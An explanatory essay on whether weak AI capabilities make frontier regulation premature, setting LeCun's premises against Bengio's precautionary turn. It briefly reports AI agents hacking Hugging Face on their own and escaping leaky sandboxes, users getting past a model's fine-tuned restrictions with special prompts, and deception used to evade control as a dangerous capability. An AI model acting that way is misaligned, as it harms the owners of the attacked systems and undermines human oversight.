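# Whether Weak AI Capabilities Make Frontier Regulation Premature

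## What does it mean to call frontier regulation premature?

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who helped invent the methods behind present-day artificial intelligence, disagree about whether governments should already regulate its most advanced forms. With Geoffrey Hinton, they won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep neural networks, which are layered programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. According to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), their breakthroughs made such networks "a critical component of computing". The three, whom journalists call the godfathers of AI, also received the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering in 2025, as James Manyika recalls in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*.

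LeCun spent years as chief AI scientist at Facebook, later Meta. In late 2025 he left to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which Fortune (2025) described as an attempt to build "world models". A world model is an internal model that predicts what happens next in an environment, including the effects of one's own actions. LeCun thinks today's chatbots lack a good one. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), the most cited scientist alive. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design.

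They disagree about whether the law should already place duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI, to guard against catastrophes that have not happened, or should wait until someone has built a system that could cause one. In October 2023 LeCun called such regulation premature, arguing that AI could not yet learn as well as a cat, according to PYMNTS's summary of the interview, *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Bengio had once thought the danger remote too. He writes in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that belief. Forlini (2026) notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that by October 2026 LeCun was the only one of the three prizewinners without deep worries about AI.

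### Frontier models and dangerous capabilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 no longer are. Frontier regulation places legal duties on the developers of frontier models, so the models it covers change as more capable ones appear. Rules on particular uses of AI are separate. For example, a rule on software that screens job applicants binds the employer who uses it, whichever model the software runs on.

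LeCun makes a similar distinction. In a 2023 conversation with the computer scientist Andrew Ng, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he said he was "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people" but saw no point in regulating research and development. The two distinctions differ slightly, because a frontier model that a company sells as a chatbot is a product, and a duty to test it before sale falls on the laboratory that trained it.

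A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause or enable large-scale harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early and detailed proposal, gives four examples: letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, hacking on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control through deception. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen has a dangerous capability even if nobody ever asks it to.

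Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable general model that "could" have dangerous capabilities. They chose "could" rather than "do" because many of the practices they propose, such as risk assessment before release, take place before anyone knows what a model can do. This definition is sensible for drafting a law but awkward for a debate about timing, since anyone who accepts it has already granted that frontier models may be dangerous. Defining the frontier only by how models rank against one another leaves open whether they may be dangerous.

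In 2023 the same researchers judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities this severe. That judgement and LeCun's cat comparison both describe the AI of three years ago.

The AI of December 2026 is far stronger. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model, Claude, to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Faisal (2026), in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, reports that Meta's chief AI officer took the proof as the clearest sign of what is coming. In July OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Bengio told UN News (2026) that month that AI was "approaching or surpassing human capabilities in many domains". But capabilities are uneven. In February Bengio, Clare and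 colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that leading systems still struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. They also estimated that agents could reliably finish coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. Agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even LeCun, who complained at a press event in Seoul in October that current AI only replays what people already know, made an exception for mathematics and software, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

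A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive. Bengio and Hinton each told TIME in 2023 that they expected AI to outperform humans at all tasks within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. This range gives only part of a timeline because it omits how much of the probability falls in the first few years, which matters most to a legislature that needs several years to pass a law and put it into practice.

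Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has established how likely it is. A motor insurer, by contrast, has decades of crash records and can use them to price the risk. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so a government that acts now has to act without them.

### Three claims behind one word

The prematurity argument is that present AI is too weak, or too unlike future dangerous AI, for frontier regulation to make sense yet. People who make this argument may mean any of three things.

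People who call frontier regulation premature may mean that there is no danger yet. This is the natural reading of the remark about the cat, and it can be checked against tests of what existing models can do, records of misuse, and incidents. One well-documented model with a dangerous capability would refute the claim for that capability. But even if the claim is true, it does not show that lawmakers can wait, because a dangerous model could appear within months. The argument for waiting also assumes that the danger will become apparent early enough for the law to catch up, which is a forecast that tests of today's models cannot provide.

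LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents because the sandboxes (closed environments meant to keep agents in) were "leaky and horribly designed" and the failures "totally preventable". This is a view about what caused the failures and how to prevent them, not a claim that there is no danger. A legislator could agree with it and conclude that the law should require better sandboxes.

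"Premature" can also mean that nobody can write a sensible rule for a system that nobody has designed. Fortune (2023) reported LeCun as saying that asking about AI safety now is like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which did not yet exist. Gizmodo reported him making a similar point about regulating jet airlines before they were invented. Someone can hold this view and still find future AI terrifying. Supporting it would take engineering evidence about how closely dangerous future systems will resemble present ones, and about whether a given rule depends on that resemblance. For example, a 1930 rule on the alloy used in turbine blades would have been guesswork, but a rule requiring airlines to report crashes would have worked for both propeller planes and jets.

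Some of the best support for this claim comes from people who want regulation. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise to go into law as it stands, and that in 2023 the field had no robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities. They concluded that governments should urgently help develop standards, but a sceptic can cite the same gaps as a reason to wait.

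Finally, the word can mean that a rule made now would do more harm than good. LeCun has also argued this, warning that regulation would hinder competition and lead to regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out. The relevant evidence is economic and historical. It includes what compliance costs, how much a rule slows research, what similar rules in other industries have prevented, and the likelihood and size of the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. Making the rule now should be compared with making it later. Someone who thinks the rule will never be worthwhile objects to the rule itself, not its timing.

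Waiting to regulate also carries risks. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. They say that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Their report, which Bengio chaired, makes no policy recommendations, and they do not present the dilemma as favouring either early action or waiting.

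The three claims rest on different evidence, so a fact that settles one may not settle the others. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against "no danger yet", but it doesn't address the worry that nobody knows what a good rule would look like. If LeCun is right that future AI will work on quite different principles from today's language models, that supports the worry about drafting rules but has no bearing on whether today's models can help a hacker.

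### Rules from light to heavy

The term "frontier regulation" also covers very different measures. One way to sort them is by what they stop people from doing before any harm has occurred and how much society loses if the danger turns out to be small.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What society loses if the danger proves small |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | Disclose safety plans, the models under development and serious incidents | Staff time, some confidentiality |
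| Testing and audits | Test models for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders check the work | Money, some delay before release |
| Trigger rule | Nothing extra until someone observes a stated capability or event; stricter duties after that | Little before the trigger, more if it goes off needlessly |
| Licence | Obtain permission before releasing a model, or before training it | Late or abandoned models, fewer small developers |
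| Ban | Stop | The benefits of the forbidden systems while the ban lasts |

The order is rough because a trigger rule is as burdensome as the duties it activates, and a legislature that sets the trigger too low has in effect imposed those duties immediately. Setting the trigger well is hard. Anderljung and colleagues suggest the amount of computation used in training as a first way to identify the relevant models, but warn that better data and new algorithms can produce leading performance with less computation. Penalties also matter, since a testing duty backed by large fines may burden a small company more than a licence that the regulator grants readily.

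Licensing shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. A company subject to audits may go ahead unless the regulator finds a fault, but one that needs a licence must satisfy the regulator first, as with new drugs, banks and power stations. For this reason Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of potential large-scale harm and lighter rules look inadequate. Although they advocated frontier regulation, they considered it premature to license the models of 2023, because doing so could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They thought governments could, however, consider requiring more disclosure straight away.

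Campaigns often mix light and heavy measures. In October 2026, Bengio and Hinton joined some 400 scientists in an open letter that called for companies to make AI breaches public and for an international regulator, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026). A duty to report breaches is one of the lightest forms of regulation, while an international regulator could impose almost anything from light to heavy measures, depending on the powers governments gave it. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Bengio has asked for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, which would go well beyond disclosure.

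Objections usually target the most restrictive measures. When the United States blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, LeCun compared the move to banning the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). The comparison has some force against a measure that keeps people away from a technology, but much less against a requirement that Anthropic tell a regulator when one of its models breaks out of a test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of current AI methods, explicitly distinguishes the two kinds of measure. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a US bill to pause AI development and outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, but calls for a federal AI agency.

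An example with invented figures shows why this is consistent. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 billion euros and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, so the expected loss is 1 billion. A ban that removes the whole risk but costs 20 billion in lost benefits is not worth it. A reporting duty that removes only a twentieth of the risk reduces the expected loss by 50 million, so it is worth its cost of 10 million. The ban would break even if the chance of catastrophe were 20 per cent, and the reporting duty would break even at 0.2 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 10 per cent can therefore both reject the ban and accept the duty.

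The sum also leaves out much of the purpose of a reporting duty. Incident reports are evidence about whether there is a danger yet, which is one of the points in dispute. A company can also describe what its model did even if nobody knows how the next one will work.

Reporting duties are still open to criticism. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the information a regulator collects about frontier models would be worth stealing, and they advise collecting no more than is clearly necessary. The duty also costs the 10 million and saves nothing if the regulator lacks the staff to read what the companies send.

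## What exactly does LeCun argue, and has his argument changed?

LeCun has made his case piecemeal, in interviews, talks and social media posts. Put together, it comes to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Today's AI systems lack abilities that animals have: a model of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning.
2. A system would need those abilities to cause a catastrophe.
3. Nobody can make a system safe before there is a design for it.
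4. More capable systems will arrive gradually, and engineers will make them safe by refining them along the way.
5. Rules made too early do harm, because they entrench large companies and slow research.

Conclusion: governments should not impose frontier regulation yet.

The list in premise 1 comes from an interview LeCun gave the Wall Street Journal in October 2024. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he credited cats with lasting memory, an internal picture of how the physical world works, and the ability to plan and, up to a point, to reason. He said that the most advanced AI has none of these.

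LeCun seldom spells out premise 2. In Seoul in October 2026, 박 reports, he said that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, but that covers only a machine takeover, not a person using AI as a weapon. He had addressed the second case in Dubai in February 2024, when he denied that a language model could tell someone how to make a chemical or biological weapon, since such models learn from public data and can't really invent anything. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post that collects his views, states the premise more bluntly. According to the post, LeCun agrees with many safety researchers that nobody can control models that write one word after another, but thinks these models are too weak to be a threat.

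The harm in premise 5 includes a few companies gaining control of AI. In a 2023 post directed at Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, LeCun warned that regulating open research could lead to this outcome, which he considered the most dangerous imaginable, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. He is content to see products regulated. He told Wired that companies using AI in industry would have to follow the strict rules that already exist there, as in pharmaceuticals, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*.

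The argument depends most on premise 2. If a system can cause a catastrophe without a cat's abilities, premise 1 is not reassuring even if it is entirely true. Premise 1 can also be partly false. A model with lasting memory but no grasp of physics would still lack much of what LeCun thinks a dangerous system needs.

The argument also needs premise 4, because premises 1 and 2 describe only the present. A government that accepts both might still want a law if it expects a dangerous system to appear too suddenly for a legislature to react.

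LeCun could give up premise 3 without weakening his argument much. Even if engineers could work out today how to make some future system safe, they could still take their time if the danger is distant and will approach slowly. Premise 5 determines how strong the conclusion is. Without it, frontier regulation would be unnecessary for now but harmless, and a cautious government might adopt some anyway. How much harm a rule does also depends on how burdensome it is.

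### Why predicting text is not predicting the world

LeCun defends premise 1 on technical grounds, most fully in his conversation with Manyika. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word of a text. The next word is uncertain, but the model can give every possible word a probability because the number of words is finite. LeCun had worked for at least ten years on applying the same idea to video. He hoped that a program trained to predict what happens next in a video would have to learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. Video turned out to be much harder, and he told Manyika he was surprised that such a simple method worked so well for text.

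A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words has to produce 100,000 probabilities at each step, which is easy for a computer. But a greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256^4096 forms. That number has 9,865 digits, so no program can list a probability for each form.

A page of text can also take an astronomical number of forms, and language models handle this by predicting one word at a time, so numbers of this size don't settle the matter. Engineers have tried the same method with images, cutting them into small squares that the model treats like words. LeCun says this doesn't work very well, because too much of the next frame can't be predicted from the frames before it. In a film of a street, for example, the earlier frames don't contain enough information to predict how each leaf on a tree will move. A model that has to predict every leaf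 uses capacity that it could have used to predict the movement of an approaching car.

LeCun's remedy is to predict less. He thinks that intelligence, like science, consists largely in finding descriptions that leave out what nobody can predict. The ideal gas law, for example, gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume and ignores the position and speed of every molecule. His method, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), trains an encoder, which turns what the system observes into an abstract description, together with a predictor, which works out the next description from the current one. One known difficulty is "collapse", in which the encoder gives the same description for everything, so the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing.

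A world model is a predictive model that also takes actions as input. Given the present state s and an imagined action a, it computes the next state, f(s, a). Applying it again gives the state after two actions, f(f(s, a₁), a₂), and so on. A machine can then plan by search. It starts from a goal, tries sequences of actions inside the model, compares each predicted outcome with the goal, and adjusts the sequence until the two match before it acts. For example, a robot that has to move a full cup across a table could find out before moving that a fast jerk would spill the coffee.

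According to LeCun, people plan like this whenever they face a new situation, but a pure language model does not, because it produces one word after another without searching. He concedes that some newer systems, which he no longer counts as pure language models, search a little by generating many candidate answers and using a second network to pick the best. He calls this a very primitive form of search and wants machines to search among abstract descriptions instead of strings of words.

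Much of this is still unsolved, so he expects to need "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and not just bigger models. Long-range planning, for example, would take a hierarchy of world models whose higher levels drop detail to predict further ahead. He leaves open how a system should choose the right level for a problem. He also sees no way to train a language model on every question it may meet. Experts can supply answers to the common questions, but there are endless rare ones, and a system that seemed brilliant can give stupid answers to those.

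Another gap is that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once a company has deployed them, according to *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026). If the world changes, human experts have to collect new data and train the model again. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, switches freely between watching others and trying things out. Each way of learning could offset the other's weakness. A program that only watches has trouble telling causes from correlations, while one that learns by acting often needs a huge number of attempts even for simple tasks. Dupoux and colleagues propose a controller that would switch between the two, and they say a main obstacle is the lack of good methods for building such a system at scale.

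This is a good case that something important is missing, but how well a system learns is a separate question from how much it can do. A slow learner with an enormous training budget can become highly skilled, and its maker can then run thousands of copies. LeCun often points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, which no self-driving car can match, but a car that needed a million hours of training could still run someone over.

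The expectation of breakthroughs is also hard to reconcile with premise 4. LeCun told Manyika that within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, practically every mobile speech recognition system used a neural network. Image recognition made the same switch within months. Few legislatures could pass and implement a law that quickly. LeCun could reply that the warning comes earlier, since an idea may take five to thirty years to go from publication to product, as deep learning did. That is a fair answer as long as researchers publish. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that talk of restricting publications was one of his reasons for leaving Meta.

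### From the turbojet to the house cat

LeCun compared AI to the turbojet of 1930 at a press event in Paris in June 2023, before he made the cat comparison. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quotes him at the same event as confident that developers would stop in time: "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." According to Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023), he thought it "just preposterous" that people might accidentally create a superintelligence that escapes their control before they notice.

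In October of that year he used the comparison to argue against regulation. He told the Financial Times that regulating leading AI models would be like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925. The debate on existential risk, meaning human extinction or something close to it, was "very premature", he said, until somebody had a design for a system that could rival a cat at learning. He said the models of the day were "not capable of planning" and "not capable of real reasoning".

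LeCun's cat comparison became famous in May 2024. A researcher who was leaving OpenAI had urged the world to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun answered on X that researchers should first have "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine that could outsmart a house cat. In the post, which Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces, he again used the analogy of aircraft in 1925, this time comparing the researcher's demand to wanting to control airliners before anybody had flown the Atlantic non-stop. (John Alcock and Arthur Brown had done so in 1919.) LeCun wrote that long-haul jets became safe through "decades of careful engineering and iterative refinements", and that AI would become safe in a similar way.

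The year in these comparisons varies, and in another version, quoted in the forum post on his views, it is 1920. The year hardly matters, but it matters that only the jet airline version is about law. The others are about engineering, and they support premises 3 and 4 without showing that a legislature should wait. The timescales for aircraft and AI also differ. LeCun described decades of work by aircraft engineers, but in the same post he expected AI to take "years" to become as smart as a cat and "more years" to match a human. If he means ten or fifteen years in all, AI engineers will have much less time for refinement than the makers of airliners had.

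The version set in 1920 also shows that premise 4 assumes early failures will be small enough to learn from, as well as that progress will be gradual. LeCun concedes there that getting AI safety slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but says that it won't wipe out humanity. Refinement works for aircraft because each crash leaves investigators, wreckage and an industry that can change its designs. LeCun asserts that AI failures will also be survivable, but the comparison can't prove it, since no air crash ever threatened everyone.

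LeCun's own research aims at the abilities he credits to cats, and it predates the house-cat post, since Dupoux and colleagues list a JEPA system for images from 2023. OODA Loop's *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence* quotes his complaint to the Financial Times in May 2024 that language models have no lasting memory, don't understand the physical world and "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk he gave in Paris the following February, in which he said that "advanced machine intelligence", later the name of his company, requires world models, memory and planning.

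During 2026 LeCun praised language models more freely but held to his view of their limits. At the VivaTech fair in Paris, according to French Tech Journal, he called them superhuman at translation and some coding, but said that they spread knowledge rather than generate it and offer no path to human-level intelligence. In July, at another Paris conference, he acknowledged that they handle sequences of symbols well. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child still learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

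Then, in Seoul in October, he made an exception for mathematics and software in his claim that AI only replays existing knowledge. According to the Chinese financial site JRJ's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), he also drew a new contrast between AI, which can now prove theorems and pass professional exams, and robots, which still fail at many chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. In 2023 he had denied that AI could reason at all. Proving a theorem is reasoning by any ordinary definition, so premise 1 has narrowed, though LeCun hasn't announced a change in his position.

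LeCun could defend himself by pointing to the word "pure". The systems that prove theorems combine a language model with search and checking, and he may have meant his earlier remarks only for models without either. That would support his technical claim but not his argument about regulation, because frontier regulation applies to whatever the leading companies build, including combined systems.

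LeCun's aircraft analogy also changed. In 2023 he compared regulating AI to regulating jets in 1925, which nobody could sensibly have done because jets didn't exist. By 2026 he was comparing AI with an aircraft that engineers build to a standard. 박 reports that he said in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets if people set suitable safety standards. He didn't say who should set the standards for AI, and he may have had industry in mind, but this is still very different from his 2023 comparison.

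### What the exception does to premise 2

In *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), LeCun says language models are strong in coding and mathematics because both involve predictable sequences. This explanation is incomplete, since a proof that anyone could predict would not be new. A better explanation, from his conversation with Manyika, is that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can rate its own attempts, discard the failures and improve without waiting for a human judge. The primitive kind of search can therefore achieve a lot in these fields.

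Hacking is software work and has the same convenient property, because an attempted break-in either succeeds or fails. If AI can go beyond existing knowledge in software, it may be able to find new ways into computers without knowing how a cup behaves when pushed off a table. LeCun's argument in Dubai, that models trained on public data can't invent anything dangerous, no longer covers this case. He would have to argue that hacking cannot become catastrophic, or that a catastrophic attack requires a kind of long-range planning that present agents lack. Either claim could be true, but neither follows from his comparison of AI with cats.

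The exception weakens premise 2 much less when the danger is a machine takeover. An AI trying to hold power against human resistance would presumably need electricity, replacement chips and some control of physical events over months or years, and LeCun's doubts about planning apply fully there.

Another argument LeCun made in Seoul also weakens the premise. He argued that a system that acts "in the real world or the digital world" has to predict the consequences of its actions, because otherwise nobody can ensure it will behave safely or get the job done. On this account, lacking a world model makes an agent both less competent and less safe. When agents were bad at everything, their incompetence could limit harm more than their poor foresight increased it. An agent that is excellent at software but poor at foreseeing consequences is more worrying.

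LeCun's remarks about safeguards support the same conclusion. 박 reports him saying that developers can fine-tune language models (train them further) so that they don't give dangerous answers. JRJ, covering the same event, reports that he admitted users can get past a model's restrictions with specially written prompts and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain its behaviour completely. The two statements are compatible if fine-tuning makes dangerous answers rarer without ruling them out. He prefers a different kind of AI, driven by explicit objectives, that would check its plans against safety constraints before acting. He conceded that this is not a simple task but insisted that engineers can solve it.

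So the refinement promised in premise 4 would come largely from replacing today's language models. People already use those models, and until the replacements arrive, LeCun's main reason for not regulating their makers is that the models are too weak to do catastrophic harm. He also said that AI may eventually favour those who defend computer networks, since defenders usually have more resources and can share information more openly. That forecast gives little guidance on what to do in the meantime.

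### What LeCun grants

LeCun told Manyika that there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, science included. He had said much the same in 2023, in Paris and to the Financial Times. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, goes further and describes an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do".

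His dislike of the term "artificial general intelligence" can obscure this. He objects to the word "general" because human intelligence is itself specialised. A 30-dollar gadget, for example, can beat most people at chess. His objection is about vocabulary and doesn't imply a limit on what machines will be able to do.

LeCun is reassured by his belief that people will stay in charge. He told the Financial Times that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, or Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. He expected developers to encode "moral character" in machines, much as societies pass laws to govern people. The Einstein example is a sound answer to anyone who thinks that intelligent machines must want power. But it doesn't address agents that do damage while pursuing a task somebody gave them, and LeCun himself told Forlini that the agents behind the summer's incidents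 were doing exactly what people had asked.

Since LeCun expects such machines, his argument supports postponing frontier regulation but not ruling it out for good. The postponement may end sooner than his comparison with a cat implies. In 2023 he wanted to wait for a design that could rival a cat at learning, not for a finished machine. AMI Labs, with a reported billion dollars of initial funding, is now trying to turn JEPA into such a design. If it succeeds, premise 3 will no longer hold, even if the company has not yet sold any robots.

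## Why did Bengio turn to precaution after ChatGPT?

Before 2023, Bengio would have agreed with most of LeCun's argument. He described his earlier beliefs in an August 2023 essay on his website, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had thought human-level AI was possible but decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also assumed that AI so far in the future would work quite differently from anything he knew, which made it hard to design safety measures for it.

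That is very nearly the prematurity argument, though Bengio didn't share LeCun's hostility to early rules. He favoured laws against discrimination by AI and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

An interview from the time supports Bengio's account of his earlier views. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), he complained that people were "grossly overestimating" the progress of AI. Machines did improve themselves, he said, but very slowly and in very specialised ways. People had to label huge numbers of images to teach them anything, he added, which is not how humans or animals learn, so "we're missing something big". *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a forum post from the same year, counted him with LeCun and Andrew Ng among the public sceptics of imminent, extinction-level AI.

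Before ChatGPT, Bengio had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. He understood the argument but thought the danger was far off, and he carried on with his research.

### Failures first, then a new forecast

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures. It gave incoherent answers in odd cases, which suggested to him that it was still far from deliberate reasoning, or "system 2" thinking, as opposed to quick intuition. Within a month or two, however, its command of language had impressed him more than its mistakes. He thought the best systems were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell from a written conversation whether the other party is a machine. He had expected this to be decades away.

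GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and reasoned noticeably better. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. If so, part of the gap in reasoning was closing through resources that any rich company could buy. He had also spent over two years on a new training method that he hoped would supply the missing reasoning. He now estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

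In June, he had given the same range in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* as a 95 per cent interval for superhuman AI. He expected human-level AI to become superhuman almost automatically, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Computers can share what they learn many orders of magnitude faster than people, who convey about 39 bits per second in speech.

If Bengio split the 10 per cent outside his 90 per cent range evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave human-level AI only a 5 per cent chance of arriving before August 2028. Yet in July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that there was "a significant probability" of superhuman AI within a few years. A 5 per cent chance may well be significant when the stakes are this high, but a senator could easily have thought he meant a much higher one.

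His first public step had come on 29 March 2023, when he signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded. He explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he signed because progress had sped up unexpectedly, and that he probably wouldn't have done so a year earlier.

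At that point he was worried mainly about harm from people who would use such systems maliciously or carelessly, above all to manipulate public opinion. He said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He also wrote that risks grow more uncertain the further off they are, and that distant risks shouldn't distract from harm to people alive today.

Over the next few months, Bengio thought more about the risk of losing control of AI. Auto-GPT, a program built around OpenAI's models, had shown how easily anyone could turn a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. He began reading more research on AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make such an agent controllable.

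He took this to the Senate on 25 July. In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he called arrival within five years particularly worrying because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need much longer to prepare. He also argued against waiting for failures and correcting them one by one, because developers tend to close a loophole only after a system has exploited it, and a single exploit by a powerful enough system might do irreparable damage.

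Bengio also told the senators that LeCun now shared his view that human-level AI might be a few years to a couple of decades away. He said that he and LeCun agreed that AI still lacked some aspects of reasoning, while Hinton thought researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients. This is Bengio's account of LeCun's opinion, but if it is right, the two disagreed in 2023 less about what AI was missing than about what governments should do before someone developed it.

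### What he says to people who would wait

In his FAQ, Bengio considers a slightly different version of the aircraft objection, which is that nobody could have worked out safety rules for aeroplanes before the Wright brothers. "I used to think exactly like this," he replies. He concedes that it is hard to regulate something that does not exist, but points out that international rules on biological weapons don't depend on knowing the exact pathogen, and that governments can require reporting, testing and audits for almost any technology. This answers the objection for general rules, but not for detailed technical standards.

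He also quotes LeCun, without naming him, as saying that people who realise a system isn't safe just don't build it. Bengio answers that they may be greedy or malicious, or may not realise the system is unsafe. In 1945 physicists went ahead with the first atomic bomb test despite some uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere.

By July 2024, Bengio had debated LeCun many times, and he collected his replies to LeCun and other sceptics in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He grants that closing the gap with human intelligence may take new breakthroughs and that progress could stall for decades, but says no one can be sure it will. AlphaGo could already plan better than people at the board game Go, while GPT-4 had broad knowledge and fluent language. A breakthrough might come from combining these abilities. Meanwhile, laws, regulators and treaties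 take years or even decades to set up.

Bengio considers it beyond dispute that nobody knows how to make a machine smarter than humans behave as its developers intend. He infers from this that people who see nothing to worry about should have to produce very strong evidence. A sceptic could fairly ask for strong evidence that a proposed law would work, but that isn't an argument that the danger is small.

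Elsewhere in the essay Bengio says that the systems of the day were "apparently not yet powerful enough to be catastrophically dangerous". So as late as mid-2024 he and LeCun broadly agreed on how weak AI was. But Bengio didn't think a legislature could infer much from that weakness about how capable AI would be in the year its law took effect, so more examples of things AI could not do would not have changed his mind.

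### Two ways to be conservative

Bengio illustrates his position with an argument between two physicists in early 1939. Leo Szilard had just heard about nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and saw that it might allow a chain reaction and therefore a bomb. He wanted to keep the idea from Germany and asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to talk to Enrico Fermi, who answered "Nuts!"

Szilard recalls in his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, that he and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when Rabi pressed him, Fermi put it at 10 per cent. Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". If he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10 per cent chance of dying, he said, he would get excited about it.

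Szilard thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unproven possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the possibility would happen and taking every precaution. Bengio thinks Fermi's attitude suits scientists, who shouldn't assert what they can't support, and Szilard's suits decision-makers, who have to guard against what they can't rule out. LeCun applied Fermi's kind of conservatism to a policy question when he called the debate about existential risk premature until someone had a suitable design.

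Bengio quotes only part of Szilard's story. On 21 December 1938, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction because he couldn't make it work. Within weeks he learned of fission, the decisive discovery. If someone who had pursued the idea for years could give up on it at that point, any expert's confident claim that a breakthrough is decades away deserves some suspicion.

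Szilard could also settle his question quickly and cheaply. He borrowed 2,000 dollars, rented a gram of radium and, with Walter Zinn, found in one afternoon in March that splitting uranium releases the neutrons a chain reaction requires. No experiment that short will show whether people can keep control of a superhuman AI. People who wait for such a result may wait too long, but if they act without it, they may never find out whether the precaution was necessary.

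His precaution failed when a French team under Frédéric Joliot published the same finding and the Columbia physicists decided to publish too. Szilard then drafted Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt, which helped start the American bomb project. Assuming the worst led him first to secrecy and then to trying to get ahead of Germany. AI companies that say they must build powerful AI before a less scrupulous rival does reason much as he did, so Szilard's kind of conservatism doesn't by itself favour regulation.

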